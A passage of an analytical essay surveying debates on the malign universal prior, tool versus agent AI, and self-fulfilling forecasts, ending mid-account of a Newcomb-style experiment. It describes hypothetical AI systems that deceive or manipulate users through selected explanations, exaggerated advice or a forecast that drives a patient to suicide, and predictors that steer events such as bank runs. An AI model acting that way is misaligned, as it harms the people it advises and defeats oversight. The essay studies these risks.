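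Xu guesses that the beings could devote a million to a billion times as much of their predictive effort to some people by ignoring those whose version of the predictor gives the beings' universe little weight. Ignoring unimportant decisions might add another factor of a thousand. A factor of a thousand equals about 10 bits of program length, so the total advantage is 30 to 40 bits, or at most five bytes.

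Xu also estimates the length of the reasoners' program, using Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few rules. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the game in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds a starting pattern and a reading rule and estimates about 16 bytes in total, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000. He considers this small because the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information. But honest programs have to account for the same megabyte, so only the difference in length matters, and an advantage of five bytes is much smaller than the estimate's uncertainty of nearly a thousand bytes.

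In Christiano's argument, a program that predicts correctly and later turns malicious needs no extra bits to state the beings' plan, because the plan follows from the laws of their universe, just as human plans follow from ours. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that simply goes on predicting correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) makes a similar objection in defence of its own proposed predictor, arguing that adding just 10 bits of "agentic instructions" to a theory divides its prior probability by 1,024. That's right if someone starts with an honest theory and adds a hidden agenda, but nobody adds one in Christiano's argument. The paper's second point is a better reply. It argues that a predictor with limited computing power can't work through elaborate plans without becoming less accurate elsewhere. The paper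 says that the threat needs more research.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* disputes the fourth step instead. The beings live in the program's working memory and can't see what it prints. For every program that prints 1 in some situation, there is an equally short one that prints 0. If the program has 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, 1 or nothing, there are 3^80 possible reading rules, and the beings can't work out which is theirs from anything they observe. They might move the iron on the Moon for a million years without affecting the output. And if their universe has matched our data so far, interfering with it is more likely to spoil the match than to improve it.

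Christiano answered in the comments that the beings don't need to know the rule, because they can write their message in many places at once, such as in star-sized clumps of matter or in the most energetic events in their universe. Most reading rules would miss all of these, but most would also miss an ordinary camera on Earth, which is what an honest program has to read. He thinks a civilisation that is trying to be read has an overwhelming advantage over a camera that isn't. His critic replied that trying doesn't help when you have no information about what works. The disagreement depends on whether simple reading rules tend to pick out conspicuous things, and neither could show whether they do.

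Cole Wyeth, a former sceptic, partly accepted Christiano's argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer in somebody's world. It allows for data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. An honest program therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet, while the reasoners' program needs almost no extra bits for this, because the reasoners only care about influencing decision-makers. But Wyeth also points out that the reasoners' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and offer enormous computing power, and that its inhabitants must care a lot about events in other universes. Their program also loses weight, he adds, whenever an important moment passes without the interference they had planned.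 He guesses that the argument probably fails in practice.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, doubts that the beings could work out what to do. They live inside a computable program, so they can't calculate the predictions of an uncomputable predictor or simulate anyone who uses it. They could study predictors that people might really build, but those would give more weight to fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe to print a few bits is very slow. A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a perfect copy of the target, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without simulating it.

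The point about speed seems more important for real machines. If a predictor discards slow programs, it discards simulated universes and any civilisations in them. It also discards exact simulations of our own universe, so its best remaining programs will be shortcuts. One commenter on Wyeth's post worried that a good enough shortcut might be a compact reasoner with goals of its own. The guarantee of accuracy wouldn't rule this out, because it limits the total error but not when it occurs, and a reasoner waiting for the right decision would need to cause only one mistake. Suppose an honest program 1,000 bits long predicts everything perfectly. The mixture's total penalty is then at most 1,000 bits, and giving the truth a probability of only one in a thousand adds about 10 bits, so the mixture could make that mistake a hundred times without breaking the guarantee.

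## Google Maps as a model for general intelligence

Even an ideal predictor only gives people probabilities, and they usually want to know what to do. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a machine could advise them without having any goals, as Google Maps already did. He noted that it plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. If he didn't like the route, he could change the settings or ignore it. In his view, Google Maps had no reason to trick him because it had no utility to maximise.

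Karnofsky called a program of this kind a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the action it has chosen. He believed that a general AI could also be a tool. It would be neither Friendly nor unfriendly, because it would have "no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind". If he was right, a tool that did people a lot of good would be a counterexample to the claim that every beneficial AI needs goals that humans would want it to have.

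Karnofsky said GiveWell didn't recommend the Singularity Institute to donors partly because the institute had neglected tools. He also thought its own plan was extremely dangerous, and he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory behind a Friendly AI. People could examine a tool's suggestions and correct its mistakes before acting, but they might get only one try with an all-powerful agent.

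### From "report" to "execute"

The idea goes back to Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011), which records a call and several weeks of emails. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, supported the institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call and suspected that the concepts of Friendly and unfriendly AI wouldn't apply at all to what happened.

Karnofsky first described a program of two lines, which predicts the result of a hypothetical action from some data and prints the prediction. That is a pure predictor. Five days later he expanded it into a planner. Suppose someone asks it for the quickest way to the airport without paying a toll:

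1. The program builds a utility function from the request. For example, each route might score minus one point per minute, and minus 1,000 points for a toll.
2. It takes an action from a fixed list and predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data. The ring road would take 35 minutes and has no toll.
3. It scores the outcome, which gives the ring road −35.
4. If this is the best score so far, it stores the action and the score. It then repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other actions. The motorway takes only 25 minutes but has a toll, so it scores −1,025. The town centre takes 50 minutes and scores −50.
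5. It reports the ring road, and displays what to expect at different times and under different conditions.

Karnofsky thought that only step 2 required anything beyond the abilities of the people and computers of the time.

The program finishes predicting in step 2. It then scores the outcomes and keeps the best, the kind of step that turns Solomonoff induction into AIXI. But it selects an action for the user, and its own output is only a report describing that action. This matters for Kenton and colleagues' causal test. The report may change if a bridge closes, just as a weather forecast changes when the pressure falls. If the user starts doing the opposite of what it suggests, the report stays the same, because no step predicts how the user will react to it.

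Changing "report" to "execute" in step 5, while keeping the other four steps the same, turns the program into an agent whose goal is the user's request. Its output is now the action itself, so the program selects its output for its effects on the world.

Karnofsky found this reassuring because if programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, as they can in most software, they can leave the execution out. Tallinn worried that anyone could put it back in. He imagined a small "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy. But he had also written that Google Maps won't drive your car unless you connect the car to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Driverless taxis now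 carry passengers in several cities, which suggests that quite a few people were tempted to let software drive cars.

Tallinn was also worried about step 2. He asked what would stop the machine from doing damage in order to answer a very hard mathematical question. Karnofsky replied that this worry made sense only for a program designed to rewrite its own code or collect its own data. His tool works with the data it has, and if more would help, it can report that and people can decide whether to get it. This makes it like the sealed machine in Cohen and Hutter's argument, which would have no reason to learn that its calculations could affect anything outside.

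Tallinn doubted that something so restricted could be a general intelligence. He suspected that the tool was either worse than people at something crucial, such as programming or predicting other people, or a full oracle that seemed safe only because people imagined asking it for nothing but directions. Karnofsky thought a tool could fall between the two. Programmers might copy the human method of prediction and run it on better hardware. The resulting system might be able to cure every disease but not to improve its own method, which took evolution millions of years of trial and error to produce.

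### Selecting the explanation

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) objected that the plain English of Karnofsky's proposal hid the difficult parts. He counted four "magical" components, meaning ones nobody had explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting the results of actions, finding a good plan, and explaining it.

Finding a plan is hard because no computer can check every possible sequence of actions. Ten options at each of 20 steps make 10^20 plans. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where a computer can work out where any sequence of moves will lead, but it still took researchers 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20. He concluded that a tool able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its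 own code. A commenter replied that automated theorem provers had already found results that people hadn't, without doing either.

Explaining answers is a bigger problem for the counterexample. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue tells you to move a pawn, and you ask why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Or suppose a tool gives you the DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody can check that the protein will fold as predicted. After taking a dozen answers like this on faith, you might ask the programmers to make the tool's plans understandable.

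The program could do this by predicting what the user would believe after reading each possible explanation, and selecting the one that would bring those beliefs closest to the truth. Step 5 then also includes a selection, this time among the program's outputs. If users began to misread charts, the program would stop showing them charts. So it has a goal about the world, because it is trying to bring about a certain state of the user's mind.

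People might well want an AI to have this goal, but Yudkowsky thought that similar goals could go badly wrong. If the program selects explanations by how good the final outcome will be, it may give users a false explanation that leads them to do what it scores highly. If it selects explanations by how happy the user will be, it may persuade people to take drugs.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that nobody needed to optimise the explanation. A fixed routine could print the plan, and another could answer questions about its effects. People would study the plan and adjust the program if the plan looked destructive. Once they were satisfied, they would carry out the plan themselves.

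Yudkowsky replied that every action has far too many effects to list, so even a fixed routine has to leave most of them out. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the program isn't designed to treat music as valuable, its output may omit this difference.

A useful tool therefore needs a lot of information about what people value, which is part of what makes Friendly AI hard. But it can use this information without having those values as goals. A predictor could estimate how likely the grandmother is to object to each plan, just as it could estimate the chance of rain. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, similarly suggests training models to predict human approval and disapproval, and using them to remove plans with effects that people would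 hate.

### The patient who is told that death is certain

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from the LessWrong commenter Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that the patient will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, as the machine predicted, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

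The example also appears in *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. The security expert Bruce Schneier uses "security mindset" to mean the habit of asking how something could fail. When he heard about a liquid that people can paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police. MIRI wanted researchers to examine proposals for safe AI in the same way.

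Suppose an honest answer from Bur's machine would recommend a drug that costs £2,000 and works 90 per cent of the time. Announcing certain death would get rid of the disease more reliably and for free, so if the machine ranks its possible answers by their predicted results, it will choose the announcement. Requiring the answer to be accurate doesn't prevent this failure, because the patient does die soon.

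A pure predictor doesn't rank answers this way. If someone gives it the patient's test results and asks for the chance of death within a year, it might output 5 per cent. It doesn't compare the effects of that answer with the effects of answering 99.999 per cent, unless its designers want the forecast to account for the patient hearing it.

Karnofsky's planner also behaves differently from Bur's machine. It lists things the patient could do, such as taking the drug or having an operation. If the list includes every possible action, it also includes suicide, which gets the top score because the utility function leaves out the patient's wish to live. The tool would then report suicide as the best way to get rid of the disease. This would be horrible to show a patient, but anyone reading it could see that the utility function was wrong. Bur's machine has the same faulty utility function, but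 it gets its result without ever showing the patient the plan.

So the example is a good objection only to a machine that selects its answers for their effects. Someone made nearly the same point in the thread where Bur first gave the example, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*. They thought a tool would tend to optimise its answer separately from how it presents that answer, and that programmers would get Bur's result only if they specifically programmed it. But they admitted that this depended on the design.

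Drexler shows how to keep the two apart even when a program is supposed to give advice that works. Let *p* be the probability that the client follows the advice, *V* the expected value of the result if they do, and *W* the expected value if they don't. A program that optimises its advice for results will maximise

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

Suppose *V* is 10 and *W* is 0. If an accurate description of the plan persuades half of all clients, it scores 5, while an exaggerated one that persuades nine out of ten scores 9, so the program will exaggerate. Drexler's solution is to optimise for the result *if* the client follows the advice, which means maximising *V* alone. Both descriptions then score 10. Manipulating the client neither raises nor lowers the score, so the designers still need some other way to make the description accurate. Drexler also notes that the plan itself can still satisfy the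 request in a perverse way, as suicide does here.

People are also less likely to catch subtle mistakes. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern relays the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary of a plan might omit an important drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible. Gwern adds that people will check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

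One commenter on Yudkowsky's reply complained that Yudkowsky had attacked only a small part of a vast space of possible tools. The commenter argued that to dismiss the whole space, Yudkowsky would at least have to show that Google Maps is secretly an agent. Others asked how anyone knew that the dangerous part was small, and whether it might contain all the tools powerful enough to be interesting. The complaint is logically fair, because the counterexample needs only one tool outside that part. But Google Maps is as limited as Cyc, and the first commenter didn't describe a more powerful tool.

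Gwern has since argued that Google Maps may be a "secret agent". He assumes Google constantly tries out changes on its users and keeps the ones that increase use of the service. If so, Google Maps is like the weather office that keeps whichever model leaves the public happiest. The program that scores the routes might still not account for how drivers react, but Google would be selecting the program for its effects on them.

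### Whose goals the tool serves

If Karnofsky's tool has a goal, it comes from the user, because Step 1 builds a new utility function from each request. The person who started the LessWrong thread suggested that a tool is something whose goals were set by someone else, but wondered how a machine ordered to pursue a goal would differ from an agent programmed with the same goal. The pseudocode suggests that the tool uses the goal to rank plans for somebody else, while the agent uses it to rank its own actions.

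A defender of the matching-goals claim could say that the utility function still counts as the AI's goal while the program is running. The same machine's goal would then change with its user, from a doctor's in the morning to a poisoner's in the afternoon. Whether it benefited people would depend on who used it, so giving it the right goals would mean making sure the right people used it.

Karnofsky still considered the tool "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would serve any user's wishes, good or bad. He wrote that if he owned one and were greedy, he would immediately start taking control of the world. He wouldn't let the AI act for itself, because he would have no need to and it might turn on him. He expected that the first reckless and unethical person to switch one on would probably win.

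But he thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people keep a check on them. He concluded that research on Friendly AI would make little difference, because greedy users wouldn't bother with it and good users wouldn't need it. Tallinn disagreed, arguing that good users might destroy the world by accident through a bug or an ambiguous question. He also thought the research could help people build a Friendly AI before anyone built a dangerous tool.

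In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom similarly warns that an oracle that works exactly as intended could give its operator immense and perhaps illegitimate power, and might be extremely dangerous for the operator too. He considers building the oracle to refuse a question if it predicts that answering would lead to a catastrophe.

This would be a sensible precaution, but it would give the oracle a goal. The oracle would compare what happens if it answers with what happens if it refuses, and choose the output that avoids the catastrophe. By the causal test it would be an agent, and its goal would be one that people want it to have. Controlling who can ask questions and what they can do with the answers would guard against misuse without giving the oracle a goal. So a tool can be beneficial without having goals, but only if the people and institutions around it provide the safeguards that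 a Friendly AI would provide itself.

### Why people might build agents anyway

People had already told Karnofsky that some teams would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that a programmer who ignored ordinary caution to gain power was unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought the answer was security to prevent people from launching such agents.

Gwern's argument doesn't depend on anyone being reckless, because ordinary customers also prefer agents. They want to arrive at their destination without driving, and good directions are only a substitute for that. People also slow the machine down. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each trade on a stock exchange, making the rest of the process infinitely fast only doubles the speed. In general, if the human takes up a fraction *h* of the time, a faster machine can speed up the whole process by at most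 a factor of 1/*h*.

Eventually the human may make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later the humans mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

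He also gives YouTube as an example of a company replacing a predictor with an agent. It used to recommend videos by predicting what people would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning, which takes account of what happens after each recommendation. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new system could "lead the users toward a different state".

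Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself and trying moves that no human had played. Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, since it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.

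This argument uses a very broad sense of agency. Many of Gwern's examples are choices within a calculation, such as which part of an image to examine or when to stop computing, which don't give a system a goal about the world. AlphaGo's games against itself affected only its own training. The argument is stronger for experiments in the real world, where a machine that can test its ideas will learn things that aren't in any existing data. The proof shows only that an agent *could* behave like a tool, so it does little to address worries about what the agent will choose to do.

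For a while, events seemed to support the case for tool AI. Windows on Theory's *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) suggested that language models might come to exceed human intelligence without being agents. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, West (2023) asked which side had been right. One respondent answered that both had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than supporters of tool AI expected but was "extremely non-agentic". This surprised the respondent, who had expected so much general ability to require agency.

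By the end of 2026, the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Gwern was right that people would want to build agents. But his claim that tools would be less intelligent looks weaker, because models gained so much of their general ability before they became agents.

Karnofsky used to think that the difference between tools and agents might explain why AI experts weren't worried. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that getting to know the field better had changed his mind about the danger.

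Drexler accepts that competition will lead people to hand over some decisions to AI, but he doesn't think these will include the most important ones. A missile defence system or a trading program has to react faster than any person can. But people usually have time to think about strategy, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. People can even take their time planning a strategy that calls for an instant response. American nuclear strategy, for example, includes plans for an immediate counterattack, but planners have revised it over decades.

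He also argues that a wide range of specialised services, including services that develop new services, could provide the benefits of general intelligence without a single general agent. To design a machine, for example, one component could discuss the requirements with the customer, another could turn them into technical specifications, and others could generate designs and test them in simulations. None of these components has the task of bringing about some state of the world.

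AI in 2026 doesn't look much like this, since companies mostly sell general models that customers use for all kinds of tasks. Drexler still expected people to build general agents unless someone actively prevented it, and hoped that powerful services would by then be available to help control them. He also saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that services working together might behave like an agent that nobody had designed.

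Drexler's argument relies on people choosing among the options, but drivers who use Google Maps often just follow the directions. When enough of them do, the app changes the traffic it describes. Gwern notes that critics in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse. An app might correctly predict that a side street would save one driver ten minutes, then fill that street with cars by sending everyone there.

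## A predictor whose forecasts change what happens

Any predictor affects the world through the people who act on its output, as drivers do with Google Maps. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, predictions affect their surroundings whenever they concern people, so nearly any useful predictor will affect the world in this way.

Changing what happens through its forecasts doesn't give the predictor a goal, just as starting an avalanche doesn't give a falling rock one. Problems begin when a predictor is good enough to foresee the effects of its own forecasts.

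### From a comment thread to an implicit goal

The argument appeared in April 2011, in the LessWrong thread where a commenter had called a box that prints Solomonoff's probabilities safe. Someone replied with a series of numbers, *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, which a predictor has learned to forecast from the earlier ones. Its forecast of the fifth number is *x*₅ = *g*(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, *y*₄). Once people act on the forecasts, the fifth number also depends on *x*₅, and the old rule begins to fail. A good predictor will eventually learn a new rule with the forecast on both sides:

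*x*₅ = *g*(*y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, *y*₄, *x*₅).

The predictor now has to find a forecast that comes true after people have heard it, which can be very different from predicting what would happen if nobody heard it. If asked who would kill someone tomorrow in a world without oracles, it might give a short list. The list might be much longer if it has to account for the police reading the answer and sending armed teams to break down doors. Similarly, anyone who believes a forecast of world war has a reason to arm or strike first.

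Muehlhauser's taxonomy of oracles turned this into a claim about goals the following year. The argument goes like this:

1. A powerful predictor with enough data will give most of its weight to a model of the world, *M*, that includes the predictor itself and the people questioning it.
2. The probability it gives to some future data *d* is then roughly the probability of *M* if *M* produces *d*, and zero if it doesn't.
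3. Because *M* contains the predictor, whether *M* produces *d* depends partly on the predictor's answer.
4. The predictor therefore takes account of its answer's effects, and "selects" predictions that make themselves accurate.

Muehlhauser concluded that such a predictor has an implicit goal that the world match its predictions, and that this goal might not suit people. He found this surprising because the predictor only applies Bayes's rule and doesn't search through its possible outputs. His surprise is a reason to examine step 4 closely. Steps 1 to 3 show that the forecast and the outcome depend on each other, but selecting requires more than that.

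### Forecasts that stay correct

Suppose the predictor publishes a probability *p* for an event, and let *f(p)* be the event's actual probability once people have read the forecast. If the event is rain tomorrow, *f(p)* is the same for every *p*. If people's reactions affect the event, *f(p)* depends on *p*, and a correct forecast must be self-consistent, meaning that *p* = *f(p)*.

Suppose a predictor publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 0.5, savers stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.10. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 0.98. Only two forecasts are self-consistent, 0.10 and 0.98, and whichever the predictor publishes will be correct.

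They aren't equally accurate, though. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² if the run happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so the expected error is

*f(p)*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f(p)*)*p*² = (*p* − *f(p)*)² + *f(p)*(1 − *f(p)*).

The term (*p* − *f(p)*)² measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and it is zero for a self-consistent forecast. The remaining term measures the uncertainty about the event itself, which is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the low forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the high one. A system that selects its forecast for accuracy will therefore announce the run, and the announcement will cause it. The system doesn't need a goal of harming the bank to do this, because a near-certain run is easier to predict than the fate of a bank that will probably survive.

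In other cases, no forecast matches the probability that results from it. Suppose the police stay away if the forecast probability of a crime is below 0.5, which makes the true probability 0.9, and turn up otherwise, which makes it 0.1. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 are then both wrong, each with an expected squared error of 0.73. A forecast of 0.5 has the lowest expected squared error, 0.25, but it is also wrong, because the police turn up and the true probability is 0.1.

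The police would welcome a forecast of 0.9 that prevented the crime. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the similar example of doctors who predict a disease in order to prevent it. If the treatment works, the warning lowers the predictor's accuracy. The forecast of a bank run is self-fulfilling and the forecast of the crime is self-refuting, in the terms of the LessWrong reference page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*.

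The crime example has no solution because the police response jumps at 0.5. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) points out that at least one self-consistent forecast must exist if *f* is continuous. For example, more police could turn up as the forecast rises, so that the chance of the crime falls steadily from 0.9 at a forecast of 0.4 to 0.1 at a forecast of 0.6. A forecast of 0.5 would then be correct.

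### Finding a forecast and choosing one

Whether the predictor has a goal depends on how it produces its forecast, which it could do in at least three ways.

The predictor could compute a posterior, the probability that its data and starting assumptions support. If its model leaves out any effect of forecasts on bank runs, as a model of rain would, the predictor will report that probability even if publishing it makes the forecast wrong.

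The predictor could also search for a self-consistent forecast. It tries a number, works out what would happen if people read it, and uses the result as the next number, repeating this until the number stops changing. A search that starts at 0.3 settles at 0.10, while one that starts at 0.6 settles at 0.98. In the crime example, the search alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

A predictor can make self-fulfilling predictions without knowing that it is modelling itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a machine whose model of the world includes a forecaster that is always right. If the model implies that the forecaster's announcement would prove false, the machine revises the announcement to keep the model consistent. The forecaster is the machine itself, but the procedure doesn't use that fact.

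Finally, the predictor could work out every self-consistent forecast and publish the one with the smallest expected error. This is the procedure that leads it to forecast the bank run from any starting point.

Kenton and colleagues' causal test helps to distinguish searching from selecting. Suppose the government guarantees some deposits, so that a high forecast now leads to a run with probability 0.60 instead of 0.98. A forecast of 0.60 is self-consistent, but its expected error is 0.24. The selecting system therefore switches from 0.98 to 0.10, even though a low forecast has the same effects as before. It switches because of what a high forecast would now cause. This is how an agent behaves, and the system's goal is for events in the world to be easy to predict. A search that starts at 0.3 gives 0.10 both before and after the guarantee.

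The search doesn't pass the test perfectly. If a low forecast began to lead to a run only 5 per cent of the time, the search's forecast would change from 0.10 to 0.05, so its output does depend on its effects. But the output would change only because a different number had become correct, and the search has no preference about whether a run happens.

Commenters on Muehlhauser's taxonomy raised an objection that this distinction supports. One asked why an approximation of Solomonoff induction would "want" its predictions to be right rather than wrong, since it treats both the same way. Another suggested that a predictor might be unable to use its influence to become more accurate. They were right about updating, because Bayes's rule has no step that compares the effects of possible answers. The taxonomy's argument depends on such a step but doesn't provide one.

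It does show that the instruction "be correct" is incomplete, because it doesn't determine which of 0.10 and 0.98 to give. The programmers have to add a rule for choosing, and choosing by accuracy is only one option. One commenter proposed that the machine answer "LOOPY" when its forecast would vary too much with the answer it gave.

### When training does the choosing

Programmers could also build a selecting system by accident. In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, a company has a forecasting machine that is meant only to be accurate. If the machine predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. According to one reply to the story, a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data, so a machine that tried to forecast its own forecast would get stuck in an infinite regress or fall back on a crude guess. On this view, the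 machine might make a self-fulfilling forecast, but it wouldn't have selected the forecast because it was self-fulfilling.

Critics answered that this depends on the training. If the machine learns from a fixed set of past cases, its forecasts can't change the outcomes that determine its score. But if it is adjusted after each forecast according to what happened, versions that push events towards their forecasts may score better and be kept. The weather office that keeps whichever model leaves the public happiest has the same problem. To avoid it, Bengio and colleagues want training in which the effects of a system's outputs never influence which version is selected.

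One commenter showed that even plain updating can lead to the same result. Suppose that when the machine predicts A, A happens 99 per cent of the time and B otherwise, but when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect. It estimates how often A happens and predicts A that often. If it starts at 50 per cent, A happens in 49.5 per cent of cases, so it lowers its estimate to 49.5 per cent. A then happens in 49 per cent of cases, and the estimate keeps falling until the machine always predicts B. The machine settles on the more predictable outcome without ever comparing A with B. If B is the bank run, the savers are harmed even though the machine has no goal.

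*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem of such feedback a general form, and machine learning researchers have studied it since. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Companies usually deal with such changes by retraining their models on new data, and the paper analyzes the effects of this retraining.

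In its simplest example, the forecast changes the bias of a coin. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 0.70 if the forecast is 0.50, and every extra percentage point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point. The model starts with a forecast of 0.70, which raises the true chance to 0.74. Retraining changes the forecast to 0.74, which raises the chance to 0.748, and with further retraining both settle at 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, as this one is once it forecasts 0.75.

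A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower expected error, counting each model's effect on the outcome. For the coin, the optimal forecast is about 0.83. This forecast is wrong, since it makes the true chance only 0.77, but it also makes the coin slightly more predictable. The expected squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, so a forecaster chosen only to minimize this error will exaggerate.

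This is close to the difference between searching and selecting. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that stability depends on how well predictions fit the data they led to, while optimality requires a comparison with the data that other predictions *would* have led to. Retraining never makes that comparison, though it can have unwelcome results. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the measure of error is well behaved and the world responds mildly enough to the model. Otherwise it may never settle, as in the crime example. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that seek a stable model converge on the least accurate one.

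*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's purpose as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models induce. But a forecast can match the outcome it induces and still be useless. A grocer who forecasts sales of 50 loaves and orders 50 cannot sell more than 50, so the forecast looks perfect even if 100 people wanted bread. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape events while their predictions remain, for practical purposes, indistinguishable from the real outcomes, and raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable. Their value matters more to the matching-goals claim than their accuracy, because the counterexample needs a predictor that benefits people.

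### Scoring rules that reward exaggeration

Statisticians have *proper scoring rules*, which give forecasters the highest expected score for reporting what they really believe. Squared error and the logarithmic penalty are both based on such rules. But these rules may not solve the problem, because most work on them assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

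In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found that when forecasts can influence the outcome, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues then studied forecasts and reactions in general. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores higher. This holds even where moving the forecast by ten points moves the true probability by less than ten. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people's reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

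Their own bank run shows how this works. After a forecast *p*, the probability of a run is

*f(p)* = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecast of 1 has a lower expected error, 0.054, because it raises the true probability of a run to 0.946, while the honest forecast of 0.9 leaves it at 0.9. So the system would announce that a run is certain, even though that is false.

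How inaccurate the best-scoring forecast is depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. In simulations with two outcomes, scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast can be off by up to 5 percentage points if each extra point in the forecast moves the true probability by a tenth of a point. In 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones was 0.10. These are toy models, and nobody knows how strongly people would react to a real oracle.

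For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that special scoring rules can make the error as small as you like, provided there is a limit on how sharply people respond to the forecast. But the stakes then vary so much that you might have to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even a rule that keeps the forecaster nearly honest rewards some self-consistent forecasts more than others, so the forecaster might cause the bank run by predicting it, and the prediction would still be honest.

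Oesterheld and colleagues have more hope for changing what the system optimises. The system can hold the probability of the event fixed while it chooses a forecast, then update the probability and repeat, rather than choosing the forecast and its effects together. They explain the difference with a game in which one player chooses the forecast and the other chooses the event's probability in response. A forecaster that moves first can exploit the response, but if both players move at once, it has to take the probability as given, and the only equilibria are self-consistent forecasts. Which equilibrium the system reaches depends on details such as where it starts. They think this approach would probably be safer, because the system reports its true beliefs and doesn't steer towards whichever future is easiest to predict.

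### People who think a machine has predicted them

These models assume that people react to the content of a forecast. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) report an experiment with 1,305 participants which found that people can react to a prediction they haven't seen. They used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that you will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that you will take both. The contents are fixed before you choose, so taking both always gets you $1 more than taking only Box B.

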